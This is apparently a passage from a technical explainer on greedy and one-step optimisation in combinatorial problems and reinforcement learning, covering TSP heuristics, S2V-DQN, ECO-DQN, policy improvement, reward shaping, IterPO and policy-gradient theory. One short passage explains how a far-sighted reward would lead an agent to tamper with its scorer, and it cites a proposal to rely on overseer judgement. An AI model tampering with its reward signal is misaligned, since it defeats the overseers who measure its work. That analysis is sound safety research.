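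The condition fails when one choice reveals where to find a later reward. Suppose a prize is in one of 100 boxes, and the agent may open two boxes or read a note that names the right box and then open one. Reading the note raises the expected value of opening the right box from 1% of the prize to all of it. But the note is worth nothing by itself, so a greedy agent opens two boxes at random and finds the prize 2% of the time. Golovin and Krause used more complicated treasure hunts to prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum without their condition.

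They also note that the framework does not directly cover choices that change the hidden state itself. It applies if placing a sensor reveals whether that sensor was already broken, but not if placing one sensor can break another.

### The worst possible tour

Greedy construction has no comparable guarantee in the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the cheapest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. One greedy rule repeatedly adds the cheapest link that can still be part of a complete tour. Suppose the fares between four cities are 1 for A–B, 2 for A–C, 3 for A–D, 3 for B–C, 20 for B–D and 100 for C–D. The rule first adds A–B and A–C. It must then skip A–D, which would give A a third link, and B–C, which would close the loop too early. That leaves B–D and C–D, for a total of 123. The other two possible tours cost 107 and 28, so the greedy tour is the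 most expensive of the three.

*Traveling Salesman Should not be Greedy* (Gutin, Yeo and Zverovich, 2001) states that for any number of cities n ≥ 2, there are costs for which greedy returns the worst tour, and that the same is true of always travelling to the nearest unvisited city. The costs in the printed proof need a small correction for greedy. With four or more cities, greedy would avoid the worst tour by taking a low-cost link back to the first city. Giving those links a high cost fixes the proof, at least if the cost of a link may depend on the direction of travel.

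Running the nearest-city rule from every starting city and keeping the best tour helps very little. With ten cities and fares that can differ by direction, there are 362,880 possible tours. Gutin and colleagues proved that the tour this method finds always matches or beats at least four others, but for some fares it matches or beats at most eight. Some other methods always find a tour that matches or beats at least 40,320.

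These are worst cases, and Gutin and colleagues report that both greedy rules perform acceptably when costs are distances on a plane. The four-city example cannot occur there, because the direct route from C to D could not be longer than the detour through A, which costs only 5.

Another remedy is to let the algorithm revise its earlier choices. The 2-opt method starts with a complete tour, removes two links and reconnects the parts the other way if that makes the tour shorter, and repeats. Each change is as short-sighted as a greedy choice, but later changes can undo early mistakes. In the four-city example, a single change can turn the worst tour into the best. *TSP Heuristics* (2003) proves that 2-opt reaches a tour no worse than average after a reasonable number of changes.

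### Learning a score for the next piece

A greedy algorithm can also succeed by using a better score. Dai, Khalil and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to supply one in *Learning Combinatorial Optimization Algorithms over Graphs*. Their system, S2V-DQN, was an early example of neural combinatorial optimisation, which uses neural networks to find good solutions to combinatorial problems. A delivery company plans similar routes every day, so a network might learn from old problems how to choose a good next step in a new one.

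S2V-DQN builds solutions to graph problems. It gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the neighbouring nodes' lists. After four rounds, a node's numbers reflect the graph up to four links away. S2V-DQN then combines these numbers with a summary of the whole graph to estimate the Q-value of adding that node to the solution. It adds the node with the highest estimate and repeats. Each choice is still greedy, but the score includes an estimate of later rewards.

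In minimum vertex cover, one of the test problems, the task is to select as few nodes as possible so that every link has a selected node on at least one end. A town could use this to place cameras at junctions so that they watch every street. Every added node gets the same reward of −1, so a myopic objective would give the network no guidance about which node to choose, as with most moves in Camera Dropbox.

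Standard Q-learning adjusts each estimate towards the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state. Dai and colleagues warn that this one-step update "may be too myopic", because the value of a solution becomes clear only after many additions. They sum the actual rewards over several steps before relying on an estimate. Both versions aim at the total reward, so "myopic" here describes how slowly later rewards affect the estimates for earlier choices.

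Dai and colleagues trained the system on graphs of 50 to 100 nodes and compared its solutions with the best that a commercial or specialist solver found in an hour. On vertex cover, the system used 0.3% more nodes than the solver on graphs of the training size and 0.6% more on graphs of 1,000 to 1,200 nodes. On the travelling salesman problem, its tours were 7% longer than the solver's at the smaller size and 11% longer at the larger one.

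Whether S2V-DQN beats simpler methods depends on the problem. On a vertex-cover task built from real data about how news spreads online, S2V-DQN used 0.2% more nodes than the solver, while the best competing method used 22% more. That competitor picks a link greedily and adds the nodes at both ends, so it often adds unnecessary nodes. On artificial travelling salesman problems, 2-opt and farthest insertion did as well as S2V-DQN or slightly better. Farthest insertion repeatedly takes a city far from the current tour and inserts it where it adds the least distance. S2V-DQN did better on a standard collection of real problems, where its tours were 5% longer than the solver's, compared with 8% for farthest insertion.

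*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Minimum Zero-Forcing Sets* (2026) still uses this design, applying it to a puzzle in which a coloured node with exactly one uncoloured neighbour colours that neighbour. The task is to find the smallest starting set of coloured nodes that eventually colours the whole graph.

### Letting the policy undo its choices

S2V-DQN never removes a node it has added, so an error in one estimate can spoil the whole solution. In *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019) introduced ECO-DQN, which starts from a random solution and can add or remove any node at each step. They tested it on maximum cut, the problem of dividing the nodes into two groups to maximise the total weight of the links between the groups.

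When a step improves on the best solution so far in the episode, the agent receives a reward equal to the improvement. It receives no penalty for a step that makes the current solution worse. It also gets a small bonus whenever it reaches a new local optimum, a solution that no single change can improve. The discount factor is 0.95.

The agent needed both the ability to reverse its moves and information such as how long ago each node last moved and how far the current solution was from the best one found so far. When it lacked either, it did worse than S2V-DQN.

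Barrett and colleagues compared the systems on three public sets of graphs, along with a greedy rule that always makes the most valuable change. The scores are fractions of the best known cut:

| Test graphs | ECO-DQN | S2V-DQN | Greedy with undoing | Greedy without undoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 125 nodes | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.879 | 0.855 |
| G1–10, 800 nodes | 0.996 | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.913 |
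| G22–32, 2,000 nodes | 0.971 | 0.919 | 0.883 | 0.893 |

On one type of artificial graph with 200 nodes, however, S2V-DQN scored slightly higher than a single run of ECO-DQN, 0.94 to 0.93. The simple greedy rule with undoing, which involves no learning, beat S2V-DQN when it started from 50 random solutions and kept the best result. In that comparison, Barrett and colleagues trained the learned systems on artificial graphs of 40 nodes and tested them on larger ones. These experiments are several years old, so they do not show how current learned policies compare with current solvers.

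The trained ECO-DQN agent often passed up the change with the best immediate result, and sometimes chose one that reduced the value of the cut, on its way to a better solution. Even when greedy search can undo earlier choices, it stops at the first local optimum, but ECO-DQN learned to move from one local optimum to another. *Reversible Action Design for Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later applied the same general idea to divisions into more than two groups and to travelling salesman tours. Barrett and colleagues suspected that even a discount factor of 0.95 kept ECO-DQN's search close to where it started, and suggested trying longer horizons, especially on larger graphs.

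## Can a far-sighted reward make one-step optimisation enough?

A far-sighted reward is a reward for one step that includes an estimate of what the step leads to. S2V-DQN's learned score for the next node and Sobel's rewritten one-period objective are both examples. Let Q∗ be the Q-function of an optimal policy. An agent rewarded with Q∗(s, a) for taking action a in state s can ignore everything after the current step, because the action with the highest Q∗ is optimal by definition.

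But nobody knows Q∗ before solving the task. A designer can more easily estimate the Q-function of the policy the agent already follows, by recording what happens after each action. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value at each step gives a policy at least as good as the current one, and repeating both the estimation and the choice can lead to an optimal policy.

### Improving a policy one choice at a time

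Suppose a delivery driver always takes the same roads and knows how long the rest of the trip takes from each junction. At one junction, the rest of the trip takes 15 minutes by the usual roads. A side street takes 3 minutes and leads to a junction that is 10 minutes from the end by the usual roads, so taking it saves her 2 minutes. She calculates this saving by assuming that she returns to the usual roads afterwards. If she makes the same comparison at later junctions and finds another shortcut, she saves even more.

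The policy improvement theorem is the general version. Let Q and V be the Q-function and value function of the current policy π. If a new policy π′ chooses actions whose expected Q-value is at least V(s) in every state s, then its expected return is at least as high as that of π from every starting state.

The proof uses the advantage of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is what the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π throughout. If V′ is the value function of π′, then

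V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E is an average over the states and actions that occur under the new policy. This is the performance difference lemma. To prove it, write each advantage as the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s). The discounted rewards add up to V′(s₀). Among the other terms, the γV(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γV(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line, which leaves only −V(s₀). The theorem follows because a sum of terms that are never negative on average can't be negative either. For the driver, the lemma means that the total time saved is the sum of the savings at the junctions she actually passes.

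The lemma also implies that π is optimal if no action in any state has a positive advantage, because the sum is then at most 0 for every other policy. An agent can therefore estimate Q for its current policy, switch to the action with the highest Q-value in every state, and repeat until no action has a positive advantage. This procedure is called policy iteration. With finitely many states and actions and exact Q-values, it reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds, because each round strictly improves the policy until it is optimal and there are finitely many policies.

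### When one round falls short

A single round can leave the agent far from the optimum. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can take 0 or 10 and end the episode, or take 9 and face the same decision again. The best policy is to take 9 every time, which is worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

Suppose the agent starts with the worst policy, which always takes 0. The Q-values then change from round to round as follows:

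| Current policy | Take 0 and end | Take 10 and end | Take 9 and continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 + 0.9 · 0 = 9 |
| Always takes 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 + 0.9 · 10 = 18 |
| Always takes 9 | 0 | 10 | 9 + 0.9 · 90 = 90 |

In the first round the agent switches to taking 10, because it values continuing as if it would take 0 at the next opportunity. In the second round it knows that it would take 10 next time, so continuing is worth 18, and it switches to the optimal policy. The third round changes nothing. An agent with γ = 0 and the raw reward would make only the first switch, because 10 is more than 9 in every round.

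The performance difference lemma explains the first mistake. Compared with the starting policy, continuing has an advantage of 9 and taking 10 has an advantage of 10. But an agent that always continues returns to the same state and collects its advantage again, for a total of 9 + 0.9 · 9 + 0.81 · 9 + … = 90. The greedy comparison leaves out how the new choice changes which states the agent visits. Oren and colleagues prove that if the agent can't return to a state, the greedy choice is the best change to the policy in that state alone. If it can return, finding the best change requires planning over repeated visits.

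### Adding hints to the reward

Designers can also make the reward far-sighted by adding a bonus for progress, but this can backfire. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, because it could collect the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

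r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays for moving to a lower one. Over an episode, the extra rewards add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potentials in the discounted sum of shaping rewards all cancel except −Φ(s₀), as long as the potential is bounded and equals 0 wherever the episode ends. Every policy starts from the same state, so their returns all shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. A cyclist who rides a loop of k steps back to state s gains γᵏΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is zero or negative if the potential is never negative.

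Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus for moving between states can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the task. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, this result relies on an assumption about the possible transitions, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result under weaker assumptions in 2022.

With shaping alone, the agent still maximises the sum of all later rewards, and the potential only helps it find good actions sooner. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets the original rewards and uses the potential as its initial Q-values. At the original discount factor, the potential is therefore a first guess that the agent can correct as it learns.

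### Setting the optimiser's discount factor to zero

The potential becomes much more important when the agent maximises only the next shaped reward. Suppose the potential is V∗, the value function of an optimal policy. The shaped reward for an action is then, on average,

r(s, a) + γE[V∗(s′)] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s).

This is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, so an agent that looks one step ahead acts optimally. The discount factor inside the reward keeps its original value, while the one that the training algorithm applies to later rewards drops to 0.

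In the A/B example from the first section, A gives a reward of 1 immediately and B gives a reward of 3 one step later. With γ = 0.9, V∗ is 2.7 at the start and 3 after B. The shaped reward is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 for A and 0.9 · 3 − 2.7 = 0 for B, so the one-step agent picks B.

Suppose the designer underestimates the potential after B and sets it to 1 instead of 3. If we leave out the starting potential, which is the same for both actions, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9, so the one-step agent picks A. An agent that still uses the full discount factor picks B, because it gets 0.9 for choosing B and 3 − 1 = 2 at the next step, for a total of 0.9 + 0.9 · 2 = 2.7, the same value B had before. An error in the potential only slows this agent's learning, but it can make the one-step agent choose the wrong action permanently.

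The training also has to treat every state the agent visits as its own one-step problem. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximising a one-step return from the starting state teaches the agent only what to do in that state.

A far-sighted reward also brings back the multi-step reward hacking that a short horizon would discourage. If B earns its 3 by tampering with the scorer, B's exact Q∗ value is still 2.7, so the one-step agent tampers. This is why Farquhar and colleagues want the far-sighted part of the reward to come from an overseer's judgement of the action rather than its observed outcome.

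### What a wrong estimate costs

The performance difference lemma gives a limit on the damage. Suppose a designer has an estimate of Q∗ that is within ε of the truth for every state and action, and the agent always picks the action with the highest estimate. The best action may look worse than it is by ε, and the chosen one may look better by ε, so a single choice loses at most 2ε. Taking the optimal policy as the current one in the lemma, the total loss is at most

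2ε + γ · 2ε + γ² · 2ε + … = 2ε/(1 − γ).

The loss can be this large. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at every step, forever. The left button pays 0.2 per press and the right button pays nothing. At γ = 0.9, the left button has a Q∗ of 2 and the right button has a Q∗ of 1.8, because pressing it once forgoes one payment. If the designer's estimate is 0.1 too low for the left button and 0.1 too high for the right, both estimates are 1.9. An agent that always breaks the tie by pressing the right button earns 0 instead of 2, a loss equal to 2 · 0.1/(1 − 0.9).

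At γ = 0.99, the same error of 0.1 can reduce the total discounted reward by up to 20. Task length still affects an agent that optimises one step at a time, because it can make the same small mistake at every step. A designer who builds long-term consequences into the reward must therefore estimate them more accurately for a longer task.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Cheng and colleagues divide the work between the estimate and the optimiser. They call the estimate of V∗ a heuristic, written h, and choose a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains on the reward

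r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)]

with a discount factor of λγ. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything else, so if h is the value function of the current policy, training amounts to one round of policy improvement. In between, the heuristic stands in for part of the future. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, for example, the discount factor is about 0.94, which shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), from 100 steps to about 17.

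If h equals V∗, the agent finds an optimal policy at any λ. Adding the same constant to h in every state doesn't change which policy the agent learns, so a heuristic can be far too high or too low overall and still be useful. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten cells in which the best policy is always to move right. They halved the discount factor and compared two heuristics, the value function of a policy that moves at random and that of a short-sighted policy. The agent learned the best policy with the random policy's values but not with the short-sighted policy's. The random policy earned less from the starting cell, but its values rose and fell along the row in the same way as V∗.

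Increasing λ reduces the harm from a bad heuristic, but slowly at first. If h is within ε of V∗ everywhere, the argument behind the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) limits the loss to

2(1 − λ)γε / [(1 − λγ)(1 − γ)].

At γ = 0.99, this is 198ε for λ = 0, 196ε for λ = 0.5, 166ε for λ = 0.95 and about 100ε for λ = 0.99. Looking two steps ahead instead of one barely improves the worst case, because the heuristic still supplies nearly all of the later value.

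The direction of the error also matters. If h greatly overestimates the value of a useless state, the agent heads straight for it, but underestimating a state that an optimal policy never visits does no harm. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic heuristics. They call a heuristic improvable if every state has at least one action for which r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] is no lower than h(s). The true value function of any policy meets this condition. The loss from using an improvable heuristic depends only on how much it underestimates the states along an optimal policy's path.

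Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, running each algorithm 30 times. In one task, a robot arm got a reward of −1 at every step until it reached a target, and the heuristic was based on the distance to the target. Ordinary training and potential-based shaping at the full discount factor both did poorly on this task, while the heuristic-guided agent learned it much faster. For four other tasks, the researchers fitted the heuristic to returns from earlier training runs. This generally sped up learning, although the gain was minor in one task, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse policy.

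Both the heuristic and the shorter horizon seem to have contributed. Lowering the discount factor without a heuristic did not improve on the same algorithm at its usual discount factor. On a hopping robot, the best λ stayed close to 0.95 throughout training, and performance dropped when λ was above 0.98. These experiments support using a shorter horizon with a good heuristic, but they do not show that a one-step horizon would have been enough.

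### Training a negotiator one reply at a time

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Columbia University, applies one-step policy improvement to language models that hold conversations. A sales assistant's first question may determine whether the customer buys five messages later, but the standard training tools score one reply at a time. Training on whole conversations would require someone to play the customer throughout, and simulated customers are hard to make realistic.

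Their method, IterPO, treats each complete reply as one action and repeats three steps:

- The current model holds a batch of conversations, and the developer records how each one ends.
- A second network learns to predict the final discounted reward from the conversation so far and the model's next reply. This network is an estimate of the current policy's Q-function.
- The model writes several candidate replies at each recorded point, the Q-network scores them, and a standard algorithm called GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

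No customer needs to respond during the third step, because the Q-network has already estimated how the rest of the conversation would go. The developer then puts the model back into real conversations and fits a new Q-network to the results.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on six negotiation tasks using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, with a fixed copy of the same model as the other party. In one task, Deal or No Deal, the two sides divide books, hats and balls that are worth different amounts to each side. Training lasted four rounds of 400 conversations each. The reward came only at the end of a negotiation, with a discount factor of 0.9 per turn. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

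The most useful comparison is with a myopic version of the same method, identical except that γ = 0. Its Q-network predicts only the current turn's reward, so it gives credit to an offer that the other side accepts straight away but not to a question that makes a better offer possible later. The scores below are average discounted returns on held-out negotiations. The "best" columns use the round with the highest return on the training negotiations.

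| Task | Before training | γ = 0, best | IterPO, best | γ = 0, last round | IterPO, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Alliance (project terms) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Craigslist (selling an item) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
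| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

IterPO's best round beat the myopic version's in five of the six tasks, but some of the differences are small for an experiment with three seeds. On Deal or No Deal, the myopic score has a standard error of 0.06, half the gap between the methods. The gaps on Craigslist, Ultimatum and CaSiNo are no larger than the standard errors. The myopic version did nearly as well as IterPO when selling an item, perhaps because a single well-judged offer can settle a price negotiation.

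The clearest gap is on Alliance, where IterPO's best score was 0.65 (standard error 0.01) and the other method's was 0.55 (standard error 0.02). But IterPO's lead disappeared by the last round. Alliance is also unusual for a negotiation, because on every issue the same option is best for both sides in every scenario. A model could do well by learning to propose that deal immediately, which takes little foresight.

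Other results suggest that IterPO did learn to use early messages to prepare for later ones. Jiang and colleagues had another language model compare conversations from before and after training on Deal or No Deal. After training, the model revealed how much it valued particular items in 57% of conversations, down from 71%, and used information from the other side in 91%, up from 83%. Conversations also became shorter, which raises the discounted return by itself, since a deal worth 1 counts as 0.81 on the third turn and 0.66 on the fifth. However, the undiscounted rewards also rose in all six tasks.

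With a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the results were again mixed. IterPO scored 0.83 on Alliance against 0.43 for the myopic version, and 0.38 against 0.39 on Deal or No Deal. On CaSiNo, the smaller model scored 0.02 before training and 0.06 with IterPO. If a model almost never reaches a deal, nearly every recorded conversation ends with a reward of 0, and the Q-network has little to learn from. A simpler method, which labels every reply in a conversation as good or bad according to whether the two sides reached a deal, scored 0.23 on CaSiNo with the smaller model and had the highest score there with the larger one.

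### Where the guarantee breaks

The policy improvement theorem requires exact Q-values and a choice at least as good as the old one in every state. IterPO meets neither condition exactly. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the Q-network is within ε of the truth everywhere and the optimiser works perfectly, a round of training can lower the return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the return could fall by 1, which is more than the whole return in any of the experiments above. The theorem therefore explains why IterPO can work, but experiments are needed to confirm it.

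Choosing the highest-scoring reply also tends to favour replies that the Q-network overrates. If ten replies are equally good and their scores vary at random, the one with the highest score is probably overrated. Oren and colleagues propose making smaller changes for actions with less certain estimates. When they tried this in a program that learns 9 × 9 Go by playing against itself, the program became about 108 Elo points stronger than the standard version, enough to score around 65% against it.

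Poor coverage makes such errors more likely. The Q-network learns from replies the current model gave, so if a sales assistant never offers free delivery, the network's score for that offer is a guess. GRPO may then push the model towards replies whose scores are too high. Collecting new conversations after each round limits the problem, because the next Q-network learns from the results of those replies. Jiang and colleagues also suggest prompting the model to vary its tone and length while it collects data. The recorded returns would then come from a different policy, so estimating the Q-function would require a correction.

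The third problem is that the same parameters control the model's behaviour in every state. Policy iteration changes the choice in each state separately, but a gradient step that improves replies in one kind of conversation can make them worse in another. GRPO raises the average score over recorded conversations, whereas the performance difference lemma averages over the conversations the new model will have.

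Suppose an update makes a sales assistant blunter with everyone. Bluntness has an average advantage of 0.1 in calm conversations, which make up 90% of the records, and −0.5 in tense ones. The average over the records is 0.9 · 0.1 − 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.04, so the update looks like an improvement. But if the blunter assistant makes half of its conversations tense, the average becomes 0.5 · 0.1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = −0.2. At γ = 0.9, the lemma multiplies this by 10, so the return falls by 2. Smaller updates reduce the risk because they change the mix of conversations less, but this does not show whether many small updates eventually lead to the best policy.

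## When do local parameter updates reach a globally best policy?

Policy gradient methods improve a policy through small parameter updates that raise its expected return. Even when the objective counts every later reward, the search is short-sighted because each update follows only the local slope uphill. It stops at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement. The policy there may be the best one overall or only better than those close to it.

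### What the gradient measures

Suppose the policy has a separate probability π(a|s) for each action in each state. The slope of the return J with respect to one of these probabilities is

∂J/∂π(a|s) = N(s) · Q(s, a),

where N(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The update therefore favours actions with high Q-values, most strongly in states the agent visits often. For a neural network with parameters θ, the formula becomes

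∇J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

In practice, the algorithm runs the policy and makes actions more likely if high returns followed them.

Both formulas use the current policy's visits and Q-values, even though the update changes them. This is harmless if the update is small enough. By the performance difference lemma, the gain is the sum of the current policy's advantages over the states the new policy visits. A small update slightly changes both the visits and the average advantage in each state, and the product of these two small changes is negligible.

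Small steps can still lead to the wrong place. Suppose a learner makes two choices in a row. Going left twice pays 1, going right twice pays 2, and a mixed pair pays nothing. One parameter p sets the probability of left for both choices, so

J(p) = p² + 2(1 − p)²,

and the slope is 6p − 4. The return is lowest at p = 2/3. A learner that starts at p = 0.6 moves down to p = 0 and earns 2, but one that starts at p = 0.7 moves up to p = 1 and earns 1. If the starting value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the learner ends with the worse policy a third of the time. Nothing about the objective is myopic here, since it counts the whole return without discounting.

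If J were concave, meaning its slope never rose as p increased, every uphill path would lead to the highest point. But a return usually depends on products of the probabilities of successive choices, and such products are generally not concave. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that the return can fail to be concave even when the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state.

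### Policies that can express their own improvements

Gradient methods nevertheless find the best policy in several classic control problems. In *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, Bhandari and Russo (2019) explain this mainly by a condition called closure under policy improvement. If the parameters can express a policy, they must also be able to express the policy that chooses, in every state, the action with the best Q-value under the original one.

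The shared probability p fails this test. At p = 0.9, going left first is worth 0.9 and going right first is worth 0.2, so left is the better first choice. But after going right, going right again gives a reward of 2 and going left gives none. The improved policy would go left on the first move, but right on the second move if the first had been right. No single value of p can express this policy.

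Bhandari and Russo give an example in which one parameter setting is best from every state, but the learner can still fail to find it. Staying in the left of two rooms costs 1 per step, staying in the right room is free, and changing rooms costs 2. At γ = 0.9, staying on the left forever costs 10, so moving right once and staying there is much better. But suppose the policy has the same probability of choosing right in both rooms, and that probability starts near zero. An agent that moves right will then probably move back at the next step, incurring the cost of changing rooms twice. Gradient updates therefore lower the probability of choosing right to zero.

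Closure does not require the parameters to express every possible policy. Suppose a helmsman corrects a boat's course once a minute, always by a fixed fraction k of the current deviation. The penalty each minute is the square of the deviation plus the square of the correction, with discount factor γ = 0.9. If the helmsman currently never corrects (k = 0), the best correction now, assuming none later, is 0.9 of the deviation, whatever its size. Further rounds of improvement give k = 0.62 and then 0.59, close to the best value of 0.588. Every improved policy still corrects by a fixed fraction, so k can express it.

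This is a small case of linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and costs are quadratic. Maryam Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that policy gradient finds the best linear policy in such problems, even though the total cost is not convex in the parameters. Bhandari and Russo attribute this result to closure and to the fact that the one-step problem, choosing the best action given the current Q-values, is a convex quadratic with a single lowest point.

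Their general theorem says that every stationary point is globally optimal if three conditions hold, along with some technical assumptions:

- The class of policies is closed under policy improvement.
- The one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points.
- Training episodes sometimes start in every state that an optimal policy visits.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the return equals the gradient of the one-step problem, with each state weighted by how often the agent currently visits it. A stationary policy is therefore also stationary for the one-step problem, and by the second condition it is the best solution to that problem within the class. By closure, no policy outside the class does better on the one-step problem. Since the agent visits every state that matters, no action in those states has a positive advantage, so the policy is optimal by the performance difference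 lemma.

The theorem also covers a homeowner who accepts any offer above some threshold. The best response to the current threshold is to accept any offer that exceeds the value of waiting under that threshold, which is another threshold policy.

Bhandari and Russo do not need closure for tasks with a fixed number of stages if each stage has its own parameters. The policy class then only has to contain a policy that is optimal from every state, although training has to start in a wider range of states. One of their examples is a shop that sets a target stock level for each period. The proof works backwards from the last stage, where it first shows that a policy at a stationary point acts optimally. In the left/right example, a separate probability for each step would not be enough, because the best second choice depends on the first.

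### Starting where the best policy goes

Now give the left/right learner three separate probabilities of going left: p₁ for the first choice, q for the choice after a left and u for the choice after a right. This class can express any policy, so it is closed. The return is

J = p₁q + 2(1 − p₁)(1 − u),

and the slope for u is −2(1 − p₁). If all three probabilities start at 0.9 and the learner takes steps of size 0.1, then after two updates p₁ and q have reached 1 and u is still 0.874. The learner no longer visits the state after a right, so the slope for u is zero. Going right first would pay only 2 · 0.126 = 0.25, because the learner would probably go left next. It therefore keeps going left and earns 1.

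Suppose instead that 10% of training episodes start just after a left move and another 10% start just after a right move. The slope for u is now at most −0.2 whatever the first choice is, so u keeps falling. Once u drops below 1/2, going right first yields more reward than going left, and p₁ starts to fall too. The change of direction takes about 20 updates, and the learner eventually gets a reward of 2.

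Broader start states don't rescue the shared probability, because they only move the dividing line from p = 0.667 to p = 0.6875. The results for learners that start at 90% left are:

| Parameters | Where training episodes start | Final return from the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| One shared probability | First choice only | 1 |
| One shared probability | Also after a left or a right | 1 |
| Three separate probabilities | First choice only | 1 |
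| Three separate probabilities | Also after a left or a right | 2 |

A designer with a simulator can start episodes in almost any state, but may struggle to know which starting states are needed. Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024) point out in *Dynamic Programming: From Local Optimality to Global Optimality* that the coverage condition refers to the states visited by an optimal policy, and the designer is still trying to find such a policy.

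If a policy is optimal from one start state and its dynamics are strongly irreducible, it is provably optimal from every state. With finitely many states, strong irreducibility means that an agent following the policy can get from any state to any other. To see why the result holds, suppose the policy fell short of the optimum somewhere. The agent would have a positive probability of getting there from the start state, so the policy would lose value from the start state too, but we assumed it was optimal from that state.

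The left/right game lacks this property because a player who goes right twice never reaches the state after a left. Going right twice is optimal from the first choice, whatever the policy would do after a left. In the paper's title, "local" means optimal at one state. The theorem assumes that the designer has already found the best policy from that state, so it does not show how to improve a policy that is only better than nearby policies.

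### How many updates it takes

Knowing that every stationary point is optimal does not tell a designer how long training will take, because the slope may be almost flat far from the optimum. Gradient dominance rules this out. Let G(π) be the largest gain that the current slopes predict for a move to any other policy in the class. The return is gradient dominated if, for some constant C,

J* − J(π) ≤ C · G(π)

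for every policy π, where J* is the best possible return. A small predicted gain then guarantees a small loss. The shared probability fails at p = 1, where the slope is positive but p cannot rise any further. G is therefore 0 although the policy earns 1 less than the best one.

Bhandari and Russo show that, for a closed policy class with good coverage, gradient dominance carries over from the simpler one-step problem to the full return. If the return is also smooth enough, the gap to the best policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T after T updates, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many updates. Under a stronger form of gradient dominance, the gap shrinks by a fixed fraction with each update.

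For policies with separate probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues show that C can be D/(1 − γ), where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. D is the largest value, across all states, of the share of time an optimal policy spends in a state divided by the share of training episodes that start there. In the left/right game with broader starts, the best policy spends half of its steps in the state after a right, where 10% of episodes start, so D is 5. If no episode started there, D would be infinite.

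With rewards between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent gets within ε of the optimum after about

64γ · (number of states) · (number of actions) · D² / [(1 − γ)⁶ε²]

updates. Doubling D makes this bound four times as large, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a million times as large. The bound is a worst case, so training can be much faster.

However, these methods cannot avoid some dependence on coverage. Agarwal and colleagues consider a long chain of states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of four actions leads forward, and the current policy picks it less than a quarter of the time. With about 1,000 states, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the best policy would earn at least 125 more than the current one. Even an exactly calculated gradient would be useless on an ordinary computer. Algorithms that explore deliberately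 can solve the same chain efficiently, so the difficulty comes from following the gradient.

### Slow learning with softmax policies

Neural networks usually produce their probabilities with a softmax function. The network gives each action a score, and the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to that score. The slope of the return with respect to one score is

N(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a),

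where A is the advantage. The factor π(a|s) means that the score of a rare action barely changes, even if the action is excellent.

Suppose gradient ascent with step size 1 trains a learner to make a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by 1. If the better action starts with a probability of one in a thousand, raising it to 50% takes about 500 updates. If it starts at one in a million, this takes about 500,000.

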